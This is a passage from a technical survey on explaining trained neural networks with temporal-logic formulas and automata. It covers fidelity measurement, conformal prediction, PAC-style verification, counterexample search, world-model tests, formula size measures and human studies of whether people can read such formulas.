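Comparing a trained network directly with its own formulas gives a better measure of fidelity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, for classifiers that learn one formula per class. They evaluated each formula on the test signals with the network's smoothed operators and with exact ones. Each of the 21,562 robustness values had the same sign with both sets of operators.

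The classifiers' predictions still changed, because each classifier picks the class whose requirements the signal violates least, which depends on the size of the values as well as their sign. With exact operators, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 98.0% on ship tracks, but fell from 99.5% to 96.4% on synthetic data and from 89.5% to 87.1% on robot movements. On the synthetic data, the network and its formulas must therefore disagree about the class of at least 3% of signals.

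### Why many formulas score alike

The three TLINet networks that made no errors on the ship tracks learned different formulas. Their conditions on x were x < 25.89, x < 31.00 and x < 37.05, each with a different time interval. If the data leave a gap between normal and anomalous signals, any threshold in the gap gives the same score.

Fronda and Abbas found the same with other data. For a train whose brakes might have failed, FERNN learned that the speed never exceeds 39.8 m/s, while a method that enumerates formulas learned that it stays below 34.3 m/s. Both had an error of about 3%. For electrocardiograms, FERNN set a lower limit on the change in heart rate, meaning that a normal heart never slows too abruptly, while the enumeration method set an upper limit, meaning that it never speeds up too abruptly. Their errors were again similar.

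A formula can be highly accurate and still differ greatly from the rule that produced the labels. In one experiment in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, the true rule required a delay below 100 milliseconds at all 61 steps and a backlog below 30 kilobytes at the last five. A learned formula used limits of 137 milliseconds and 55 kilobytes over different intervals, but it classified 96.9% of the validation signals correctly.

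Preferring short formulas doesn't resolve this, because changing a threshold doesn't change a formula's length. But someone explaining an existing network can run it on new signals. To choose between thresholds of 34.3 and 39.8 m/s, they could give the network a journey with a top speed of 37 m/s.

### Explaining robot policies with weighted STL

Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, start from trained networks that choose a robot's next action from its current state. These networks, called policies, don't classify signals, so the researchers had to create the labels themselves. For each policy, they recorded 500 runs as positive examples and 500 runs of a robot acting at random as negative examples. They used 80% of the runs for training and 20% for testing.

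Their network, TLNet, learns a formula with two parts: a task the robot completes at some point (F) and a constraint it obeys throughout (G). Both parts use eight or ten predicates that the user supplies, such as "the robot is at the goal", and their negations. In weighted STL, each predicate also has a number for its importance. With eight predicates, there are initially 256 such weights, and TLNet reduces them in three ways:

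1. Before training, it discards predicates that are always, sometimes or never true in nearly the same proportions of positive and negative runs.
2. During training, penalties discourage it from using the same predicate in several places.
3. After training, it removes any zero weights and the smallest remaining one, then retrains. It repeats this up to 20 to 34 times, depending on the environment, and stops early if one of the two parts has only one weight left.

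Yuasa and colleagues tested TLNet on seven policies in three simulated environments. Five policies play capture-the-flag on a grid, one controls an arm that pushes a block to a target, and one steers a robot to a goal while another robot chases it. For the last policy, seven of ten TLNet training runs produced the formula F(robot at goal) ∧ G ¬(robot at chaser). A training run took two to three minutes on average.

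They report three measures besides classification accuracy, each ranging from 0 to 1. Conciseness is higher when each part has fewer predicates. Consistency is higher when repeated training runs produce the same parts. Strictness is higher when the formula uses more "and" and less "or". They compared TLNet with NN-TLI, which removes weights that don't affect accuracy, with STONE, which keeps only the three or five largest weights, and with a decision tree that learns unweighted STL. The table shows results for one capture-the-flag policy and the other two tasks.

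| Task | Measure | TLNet | NN-TLI | STONE, five weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | conciseness | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| | consistency | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Pushing a block | accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| | conciseness | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | consistency | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
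| Navigation | accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | conciseness | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| | consistency | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The methods are nearly the same in accuracy, but TLNet's formulas are clearly more concise than those of the other two neural methods. Much of that conciseness comes from pruning. Without pruning, conciseness on the capture-the-flag task fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and accuracy fell from 95% to 78%.

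The comparison with the decision tree is less clear. The tree's most frequent formula appeared in all ten runs for every policy, but its consistency score is only 0.50 when the formula lacks a task or a constraint, because a missing part counts as zero. For one capture-the-flag policy, Yuasa and colleagues reported conciseness scores of 0.50 for the tree and 0.38 for TLNet, although they write that TLNet was more concise than every baseline.

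The conciseness scores also don't match the published definition, which divides 1 by the number of predicates in each part of the formula, the task and the constraint, and averages the two results. All ten formulas for the pushing task have one predicate in the task and two in the constraint, which should give 0.75, but the reported score is 0.42. The reported score fits if each count is one higher, so anyone reusing the measure should check how they count predicates.

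The operator G in these formulas doesn't strictly mean "always" either. TLNet computes it with the kind of weighted average that gave the wrong sign in the five-step example. If a condition holds with robustness 0.5 at 100 steps and fails with −0.5 at one step, TLNet's settings give "always" a smoothed value of about 0.43, whereas the exact value is −0.5. The effect is visible in the pushing task, where STONE's formula is G(block at target). Yuasa and colleagues point out that the block can't be at the target throughout a run, yet the formula classifies 97% of runs correctly. With an exact "always", it would reject every run and be right only about half the time.

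High accuracy in this study means that a formula distinguishes the trained policy from random movement, which is much easier than predicting what the policy will do. In the navigation task, STONE's formula F(robot at goal) is 96% accurate without mentioning the chaser, and adding the correct constraint raises accuracy by only about one percentage point. Any other policy that reaches the goal would also satisfy STONE's formula. In the pushing task, TLNet missed the rule that the gripper must not touch the obstacle, probably because the recorded runs contained too few such contacts. Yuasa and colleagues also tried negative runs in which the robot took the policy's least likely action at each step, and got almost the same results. Negative runs from other competent policies would test fidelity more strictly.

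### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's single answer into a set of possible labels with a guaranteed maximum error rate. After training, the user scores how poorly each signal's true label fits the classifier's output on a separate calibration set. For a guarantee of 90%, the user sets a threshold that at least 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new signal, the prediction set contains every label whose score is within the threshold. This set includes the true label with at least 90% probability, provided the new signal and the calibration signals are exchangeable, for example because they are independent samples from the same source.

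In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that there is no standard criterion for the quality of a learned STL formula, so they apply conformal prediction. They score a signal 0 if its robustness is on the correct side of zero and outside a margin around zero, 1 if it is inside the margin, and a large number M if it is on the wrong side and outside the margin. They also build a smooth version of the procedure into training to keep the prediction sets small.

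A user needs to know the average size of the prediction sets as well as the guarantee, because a bad formula can also satisfy the guarantee. Suppose a formula puts 15% of the calibration signals on the wrong side and outside the margin. The threshold for 90% coverage is then M, so every prediction set contains both labels, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the predictions useless.

Coverage can also vary between classes, so Wang and colleagues calibrate each class separately. With a 90% target and one threshold for all classes, coverage of the worst-covered class was only 79% on ship tracks, 46% on synthetic data and 75% on robot movements. Separate thresholds raised these figures to about 92%, 87% and 87%. For the robot movements, the average prediction set grew from 1.13 to 1.25 labels.

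This guarantee covers the label, not whether a signal satisfies the formula for its class. On the robot movements, the classifier was 90.1% accurate before Wang and colleagues adjusted its thresholds, but only 57.9% of signals satisfied their own class's formula and violated all the others. For the task of rotating an object, the learned formula required a height slightly outside the range of the recorded movements. No test signal satisfied it, so it would mislead anyone who read it as a description of the task. The classifier still identified 71% of the signals correctly because they violated the other classes' requirements more.

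*From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs* gives a guarantee about formulas instead of labels. The method runs an STL learner up to ten times and keeps formulas that are short and different enough from each other. It calibrates its selection rules on many earlier tasks so that, with a chosen probability, the set contains at least one formula above a target accuracy. The guarantee applies only to new tasks from the same distribution, and it doesn't identify the accurate formula. To pick a formula, the method compares the answers they all give and chooses the formula whose lowest agreement with any other is highest. On data from a 5G test network, with a target of 80%, the chosen formulas were about 87% accurate, against 66% for a single run of the learner.

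All three methods calibrate against true labels, so their guarantees don't cover agreement with a separate network. If they were calibrated on that network's answers instead, a prediction set would contain the network's answer with the chosen probability, and a set of formulas would contain at least one with the target fidelity. Large prediction sets would still be uninformative, and the user would still have to find the faithful formula in the set.

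## Testing whether the explanation agrees with the network

A learner only guarantees that its explanation fits the words it has seen. To find out whether the explanation also fits other words, a second program, the verifier, compares it with the network. Ghosh and Neider build their method around this exchange, and Mayr and Yovine's automaton extraction uses the same test:

1. The learner proposes an explanation that is correct on all the words collected so far.
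2. The verifier draws random words and runs both the network and the explanation on them.
3. If the two disagree on a word, the verifier returns this counterexample with the correct label, and the learner makes a new proposal.
4. If they agree on every word, the loop ends.

Suppose the network accepts exactly the words in which some a is immediately followed by b, and the learner looks for the smallest formula that fits the examples it has. It starts with no examples, so it might propose the formula a, which means "the first symbol is a". The verifier finds that the network accepts cab, so the learner might try c next. The verifier then finds that the network rejects ccb. No formula of size 1 is true of cab and false of ccb, so the learner moves to size 2 and might propose F a. This formula is true of acb, which the network rejects, so the loop continues until a proposal such as F(a ∧ X b)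 passes the test.

### How many words to test

In round i, Ghosh and Neider's verifier tests (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ) words, rounded up, where ε is the error the user will tolerate and δ is the acceptable risk that the final explanation has an error of ε or more. With both set to 0.05, the verifier tests 74 words in round 1, 199 in round 10 and 1,366 over all ten rounds. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the alphabet.

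The proof asks how likely a bad explanation is to pass:

- Suppose the proposal in round i disagrees with the network on at least a share ε of words. A random word then fails to reveal this with probability at most 1 − ε. If the round has r independent words, they all fail to reveal it with probability at most (1 − ε)^r.
- This is at most e^(−εr), because 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε).
- The formula for r makes εr at least i ln 2 − ln δ, so the probability is at most δ/2^i.
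- The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The probability that a bad proposal passes in any round is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ.

For ε = δ = 0.05, a proposal that is wrong on exactly 5% of words passes round 1 with probability 0.95^74, or about 2.2%. The number of words has to grow each round because, if the verifier always tested only 74, the chance of accepting at least one of ten such proposals would be about 20%. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses another formula that works, testing (i/ε) ln(2/δ) words in round i, which also starts at 74 words but reaches 738 in round 10.

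The proof requires new words in every round, because the learner could fit its proposals to words the verifier reused. The guarantee covers only a single run. Someone who runs the extraction 20 times and keeps the smallest explanation may select one that passed by luck. With δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one of the 20 is bad can be as high as 64%.

### Stopping the loop early

When the loop stops at a limit on time or size, the last proposal has usually failed its test. If it disagreed with the network on k of r words, Mayr and colleagues can still guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that its error is below any value greater than

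(ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from r. Ghosh and Neider print r − 1 in the denominator, but the derivation gives r − k.

This bound is often too weak to be useful. If the explanation fails on 10 of 199 words, an observed error of 5%, the bound is 21%. If it fails on 80 words, or 40%, the bound is 113%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The derivation does not account for how unlikely it is that an explanation with a small error is wrong on all k words.

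Mayr and colleagues (2021) use a stricter version that covers every possible outcome of the algorithm, not just one run. For a network trained on two kinds of brackets, the average bound rose from 0.56% with a target error of 0.5% to 4.4% with a target of 0.05% and 16% with a target of 0.005%, so stricter targets led to weaker guarantees.

A separate test is more informative. The user keeps the last proposal unchanged, draws 1,000 new words and counts the disagreements. If there are 50, the error is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Ghosh and Neider also use a separate test set to judge explanations from runs that stopped early.

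### When a bad explanation passes

The guarantee holds only for the distribution the test words are drawn from. Suppose a network over {a, b, c} accepts only words made entirely of a's, and the verifier draws ten-symbol words uniformly at random. The network accepts only one of the 59,049 possible words. The explanation "reject everything" therefore passes the first round about 99.9% of the time, even though it is wrong about every word the network accepts. To find the accepted ten-symbol word with 95% probability, the verifier would need about 177,000 random words.

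The guarantee holds here, since the explanation is wrong on far less than 5% of words, but the chosen distribution gives almost no weight to the words that matter.

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever one answer is rare. If a network accepts 2% of words, an explanation that rejects every word has 98% fidelity. The table compares it with a much better explanation on 10,000 words, of which the network accepts 200.

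| Explanation | Overall agreement | On the 200 accepted words | On the 9,800 rejected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Accepts 190 of the 200 and 190 others | 98% | 95% | 98% |

A user should report agreement on accepted and rejected words separately, because a combined figure hides the difference. This requires enough words of both kinds. A random sample of 1,000 words would contain only about 20 accepted ones, and if the explanation is right on 19 of them, its true agreement on accepted words could be between about 75% and almost 100%. It is better to keep drawing words until a few hundred accepted ones have been found.

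Query regions create the same problem because Ghosh and Neider count errors over all words, inside and outside the region. If the region contains only 2% of words, an explanation can be wrong about every word in it and still meet a 5% error target. Drawing some of the test words from inside the region solves this.

For a large region, one can draw random words and discard those outside it. For a small one, it is faster to convert the region's formula into a DFA and count, for each state and remaining length, how many continuations lead to acceptance. The program then chooses each symbol with probability proportional to the number of accepted words that it can still lead to, which makes every word in the region equally likely. For example, six words of length 3 over {a, b, c} contain ab. Four begin with a, one with b and one with c, so the program chooses a as the first symbol with probability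 4/6 and b or c with probability 1/6 each.

Fidelity also depends on the length of the test words. For a network that has learned F a over three symbols, the explanation "accept everything" has a fidelity of 56% on words of length 2, 98.3% on words of length 10 and 99.97% on words of length 20, because long random words nearly always contain an a. Drawing uniformly from all words of up to ten symbols doesn't solve this, since two thirds of them have length 10. It is better to draw the length first and then the word, and to report agreement for each range of lengths. The test should include words longer than those in the training data, where a network is more likely to deviate from the rule it learned.

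If the network is already in use, its real inputs should form another test set. They show how often the explanation agrees with the network in practice, while artificial words are better for finding unusual faults.

### Searching for counterexamples with the hypothesis

Random sampling does not use what the learner has already found. Weiss and colleagues' refinement method instead uses the network's state vectors to look for conflicts with the hypothesis. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud also combine L\* with a partition of the state space, using hyperplanes to divide it. A third approach, conformance testing, comes from software engineering and uses the structure of the hypothesis.

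A conformance test has three parts. The first leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis, the second explores from there, and the third, a suffix, checks which state the system has reached. In the automaton for "contains ab", for example, b can serve as the suffix.

Exhaustive conformance testing can prove that the hypothesis is correct, provided the network behaves like an automaton with at most m states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) lists this as a main advantage, and lists as a drawback that the number of tests grows exponentially with m. If the hypothesis has n states, the middle parts of the tests must include every sequence of up to m − n + 1 symbols. For a three-state hypothesis over three symbols, allowing for 10 additional states takes more than half a million tests, and allowing for 20 takes more than 30 billion. Ghosh and Neider suggest conformance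 testing as a way to learn exact explanations, but the exactness would depend on the assumed limit m, and nobody knows a useful limit for a trained network.

A version that needs less computation chooses the middle part at random. It gives no proof, but it returns to every known state and searches from there. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) compares this guided testing with random sampling and with refinement, in experiments first published in 2022. All three methods used L\* on networks with two layers of 50 units that had made no errors on their training or validation words. Each extraction had a limit of 500 seconds. The table shows the number of states in the final automata for the seven Tomita languages.

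| Language | Smallest DFA for the intended language | Refinement | Random sampling | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

For languages 1 to 4, refinement returned automata of the size the intended language needs, but guided testing found that three of those four networks misclassify some words. For language 7, the two-state automaton is too small even for the intended language.

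Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate, because L\* adds states only when a counterexample requires them. A larger automaton accounts for more of the network's known answers, but comparing sizes doesn't measure fidelity, and the gain may be tiny. In a separate run on language 3, random sampling needed 33,929 words to find an error in the five-state automaton, so the automaton probably disagreed with the network on about one random word in tens of thousands. Guided testing found an error after 1,428 words. Each later counterexample took at most 124 words, and the automaton grew from 5 to 431 states in seven rounds.

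Which automaton is better depends on the user. The five-state automaton, with a short list of exceptions, is better for someone who wants to know the rule that the network nearly always follows. Someone who has to rule out dangerous answers most needs the exceptions, and guided testing finds them sooner.

Guided testing also found gaps in the explanations themselves. For balanced parentheses mixed with letters, random sampling with ε = 0.001 found two counterexamples and then accepted the automaton. Guided testing found further counterexamples after 15 to 354 tests (166 on average). All six published counterexamples are balanced words nested three deep, which suggests the extraction had stopped before it reached that depth. A variant that mostly chooses symbols leading to a different state needed only 1 to 14 tests. It suits this language because letters never change the nesting depth, so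 tests made up mostly of letters reveal little.

These figures come from single runs that Muškardin chose as representative, so they don't show how much the results vary. Refinement did better in Weiss and colleagues' own experiments, reaching a nesting depth of 8.

*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, by Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, describes the winning entry in a 2023 competition. The entry used guided testing on networks that the researchers hadn't trained. For one network, it extracted an 18-state automaton with an error of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden test words, but stronger testing found many counterexamples. For another, increasing the automaton from 200 to 7,708 states reduced the error only from 0.12% to 0.075%. For a third, the method found no meaningful structure.

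*Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) states that whether active learning reaches the correct automaton depends mostly on how strong this test is. Guided testing can also check a formula if a program first converts it into a DFA. But the test words don't come from a fixed distribution, so they provide neither a PAC guarantee nor an estimate of fidelity. It therefore makes sense to find counterexamples with guided tests first, then measure the final explanation's fidelity on random words.

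### Learning only the violations

A user who wants to check a single requirement may not need an explanation of the whole network. Mayr and colleagues apply L\* to the set of words that the network accepts but that violate the requirement. The program answers yes to a membership query only if the network accepts the word and the word violates the requirement. The requirement can be any condition that a program can check on a word, even one that no DFA can express.

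If L\* returns an automaton that accepts nothing and has passed its last test, then with confidence 1 − δ the network violates the requirement on at most a fraction ε of words. If the automaton accepts any word, the network certainly violates the requirement, because L\* creates an accepting state only after a membership query has returned yes. The automaton then approximately describes all the violations.

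The alternative is to extract an automaton from the network and give it to a model checker. This can raise false alarms, as Mayr and colleagues found with a network trained on the actions of a car's cruise control. They checked a requirement about when the brake action may occur. Ten extraction runs with the two less strict settings produced five automata that violated the requirement, but the network rejected every violating word that the model checker found. Testing two million more random words for each of these automata also revealed no real violation. Learning the violations directly gave an empty automaton in every run, in less than a second.

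The method also found real faults, for example in a network that classified logs from a distributed file system as normal or anomalous. In a test on 33,600 logs, the network had never labelled an anomalous log as normal. Thirteen message types didn't occur in any normal training log, so Mayr and colleagues checked whether the network rejected every log that contained one, and found that it didn't. The method found the first violation after 1.3 to 5.6 seconds on average, depending on the settings, and the automaton showed that the network can miss such a message among the first two entries.

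A check that finds no violation needs more caution. A network for two kinds of brackets misclassified about 0.35% of its validation words, so it did break the rule, but most of the completed runs found no violation. For another network, meant to recognise a particular pattern in DNA, extracting a full automaton always ran out of time, whereas the check for violations passed with 105,967 test sequences. The check would also pass if the network accepted hardly any random sequences, because a sequence the network rejects can't count as a violation. The user should therefore report how many test words the network accepted.

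*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the automaton of the whole network but checks it against the requirement while L\* is still building it. When the automaton violates the requirement, the program can run the violating word on the network. If the network accepts the word, the violation is real. Otherwise, the word is a counterexample for L\*. In experiments, this method found misclassified words faster than random sampling or checking a finished automaton. It often found families of them, because repeating a loop in the automaton any number of times produces more candidates.

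Mayr and colleagues also used their method to compare two networks, by learning the set of words on which they disagree. The resulting automaton led them to discover that one network rejected the empty word. The same construction could compare a network with its explanation, and the user would get a description of where the explanation fails instead of a single fidelity score.

### Testing whether the network keeps track of the right states

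Generative models, which predict the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a finished word, need a different test. A common one checks whether the predicted symbol is allowed. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can reveal little. In its example, two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A model that gives each column the same probability, whatever the state of the game, still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all states, because columns are rarely full.

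They therefore test longer continuations. The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which also underlies L\*: two histories lead to the same state of the smallest DFA exactly when they allow the same continuations. For example, with brackets nested up to three deep, `((` and `()((` both leave two brackets open, so a model should allow the same continuations after each. The histories `(` and `((` leave different numbers open, but a test of one symbol can't distinguish them because both allow either bracket next. A test of two symbols can, because `))` is possible only after `((`.

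Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are possible after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as possible only after the first. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

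A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. The last column shows how often each model still produced a valid route when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a valid turn chosen at random.

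| Training data | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest routes | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, so they look equally good on the usual test. The new tests identify the two that fail after a detour. The random-walk model handled detours well, although it failed the compression test for half the states. In this experiment, confusing different states did more harm than treating one state as two.

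Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that solved puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The tests require a known automaton, which is available for a street map but not for most networks. A user can substitute an extracted automaton and check whether the network merges and separates histories as the automaton does. For a network that accepts or rejects words, this is close to conformance testing, which uses final suffixes for the same purpose. A failure would mean that the extracted automaton misdescribes the network, not necessarily that the network has learned the wrong rule.

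### Same answers, different computation

All these tests compare outputs, so even an explanation that agreed with the network on every word might not describe how the network computes its answer. Ghosh and Neider state that they explain a network's input-output behaviour, not how it works internally. For example, to decide whether a word has an even number of a's, one network could update a single "even or odd" value after every symbol, while another could add up all the a's at the end and check whether the total is even. The same two-state automaton describes the outputs of both, but only the first network goes through the automaton's states one by one.

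A network's internal vectors can contain an automaton's state without the network using it consistently. Vafa and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current intersection from the taxi models' internal vectors. It was right more than 90% of the time, even for the two models that failed after detours. To show that a network uses an automaton's states, a researcher would have to change the part of the vector that represents the state and check whether later outputs change as the automaton predicts.

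The difference matters when someone trains the network further or removes some of its units. These changes act on the network's computation. An explanation that matches the outputs but doesn't describe the computation gives little reason to expect a particular result after the change, so the user has to test the agreement again.

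## Measuring size, and whether people understand small formulas

Papers on extracted explanations usually report size as a substitute for readability. Ghosh and Neider explicitly use the size of a formula to measure how easily a person can understand it, and argue that a large formula may be as hard to understand as the network itself. But papers count size in different ways, and the few experiments with human readers have so far given little support to the assumption that size indicates readability.

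### One rule, several sizes

The size of G F a, "the last symbol is a", can be anything from 2 to 13, depending on the count.

| Count | Size |
|---|---|
| Nodes or distinct sub-formulas, with F and G as operators | 3 |
| Distinct sub-formulas, using only ¬, U and "true" | 6 |
| Nodes, using only ¬, U and "true" | 7 |
| Distinct sub-formulas, using only ¬, ∨ and U | 7 |
| Nodes, using only ¬, ∨ and U | 13 |
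| States of the smallest DFA over {a, b} | 2 |
| Transitions of that DFA | 4 |

Without F and G, the formula becomes ¬(true U ¬(true U a)). Its syntax tree has seven nodes but only six distinct sub-formulas, because "true" occurs twice. If the grammar also has no symbol for "true", a ∨ ¬a can replace each occurrence, which gives the 13 nodes.

Ghosh and Neider count distinct sub-formulas, while Bathie and colleagues count nodes. Both papers define F and G as abbreviations, so a reader must also check whether a reported size refers to the formula before or after expansion. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) treats ¬q as one unit in G(p → F ¬q) and gives the formula a size of 5, whereas a plain node count gives 6.

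The two main counts, nodes and distinct sub-formulas, can differ greatly when a formula repeats its parts. Take the rule "the first eleven symbols are all a". Written as a ∧ X(a ∧ X(a ∧ …)), it has 31 nodes and 21 distinct sub-formulas. The same rule can be written as φ₁₀, where φ₀ = a and φᵢ₊₁ = φᵢ ∧ X φᵢ. This version also has 21 distinct sub-formulas, but its tree has 3,070 nodes. Counting distinct sub-formulas makes sense for a program that stores each one once, but a person reading the printed formula has to get through all the nodes.

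Papers often give only the number of states in an automaton. *CEDAR* (2026), which learns automata for rules in the computer game Minecraft, reports five states for "mining only at night" and nine for "sleep at night". These counts leave out the transitions, which may make up most of the diagram. *LTLZinc* (2025) points out that symbolic automata, which have conditions on their transitions instead of single symbols, can be exponentially more concise. For example, if each step has ten yes-or-no features, an ordinary DFA and a symbolic automaton for "the battery is low at the last step" both have two states. The DFA needs 2,048 table entries, while the symbolic automaton needs four arrows, labelled "low" or "not low".

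### Putting formulas and automata on one scale

A DFA with five states and a formula with five sub-formulas contain different amounts of information, so comparing their sizes requires a common measure. Each DFA state has one transition for every symbol of the alphabet, while each sub-formula has one operator or symbol and at most two operands.

Researchers can measure size as the length of an encoding in bits. For a formula, a program can write each operator before its operands, which makes brackets unnecessary, and use a fixed number of bits per item. With eight operators and three symbols, each item takes four bits, so F(a ∧ X b) takes 20. For a DFA, the program can list whether each state accepts and where each symbol leads. The three-state DFA for the same rule then takes 3 × (1 + 3 × 2) = 21 bits, so the five-item formula and the three-state DFA are almost equal in length. If the symbols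 are the 38 characters of lower-case e-mail addresses, however, the formula takes 30 bits and the DFA 231. An encoding that groups all the other characters under "anything else" would remove most of that difference, so researchers should choose the encoding before they see the results.

Another option is to translate both explanations into the same representation, for example by converting the formula into a DFA and comparing the numbers of states. This measures the complexity of the rule regardless of how it is written. The formulas with 31 and 3,070 nodes count as equally large because they have the same smallest DFA. But this method puts formulas at a disadvantage when the DFA is exponentially larger than the formula.

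A reading task measures understanding directly, instead of assuming that size predicts it. Researchers give one group a formula and another an automaton, ask each group which words theirs accepts, and record errors and time. This requires many participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percentage points, as in the experiments below, researchers need roughly 35 to 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

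Such a task could also test Ghosh and Neider's main argument for formulas. They argue that a formula describes what a language is, while an automaton describes how to compute it, and that LTL is close to plain English because it has no variables. G F a is a difficult case for this argument because someone who learned LTL on infinite sequences will probably read it as "a keeps recurring", whereas the two-state diagram makes it fairly easy to see that only the last symbol matters.

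### Can people check a formula?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can use formulas to check a robot's behaviour. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods, from a volunteer pool open to the general public and from formal-methods research groups.

Each participant judged 30 cases out of a set of 60. A case showed the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, together with an STL formula that restricted the blue team's movements. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

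- The formula is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- The formula is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The formula is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants also rated their confidence. The formula appeared in raw form, as indented English text, or as a decision tree. Before the test, everyone received instructions and practice questions with feedback.

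Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average about 50%, because half the formulas in the set were valid.

Participants did lean towards answering "valid". They were mostly right about valid formulas and mostly wrong about formulas that allowed a losing plan, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The bias towards "valid" is a serious problem for anyone who reads an explanation to find a network's faults, because it makes the faults easy to miss.

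Participants were barely more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations). Those familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases, although familiarity was only weakly correlated with the score (0.28). Most participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. This weakens the argument that a formula is readable because it translates easily into English.

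The complexity of the formula had no significant effect either. Siu and colleagues measured it by the number of symbols, counting repetitions (17 to 49), and by the depth of the syntax tree (2 to 4). This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the experiment included no very short formulas. F(a ∧ X b), for instance, has only five nodes. The task also required people to think through all possible plans on a map, which may have taken much more effort than reading the formula. And scores were already low, so they had little room to fall further on longer formulas. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex formulas and think stronger factors may have masked the effect.

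### Practice and feedback

In a second experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten formulas in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. A control group just answered, while two other groups first had to draw routes for the blue player. They had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it before answering "invalid". One of these groups also learned immediately whether each route satisfied the formula.

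| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. The overall average of 65% isn't directly comparable with the 45% in the first experiment, because a guess between two answers is more likely to be right. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from practice, since the practice lasted only one session and each group had only 13 to 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded participants who had given up. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the effect of drawing routes with feedback could be anywhere from about −6 to +16 percentage points.

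Without feedback, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy. But even people who drew correct routes could give the wrong answer. When a formula was invalid, wrong answers were *more* likely than right ones to come with routes that satisfied it. Participants could apparently find winning plans that obeyed the formula but overlook the losing one.

Complexity again had no significant effect, this time for formulas with 43 to 97 symbols and depths of 3 to 5. These formulas were even longer than those in the first experiment, so neither experiment provides much evidence about short ones.

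### How trained readers misread short formulas

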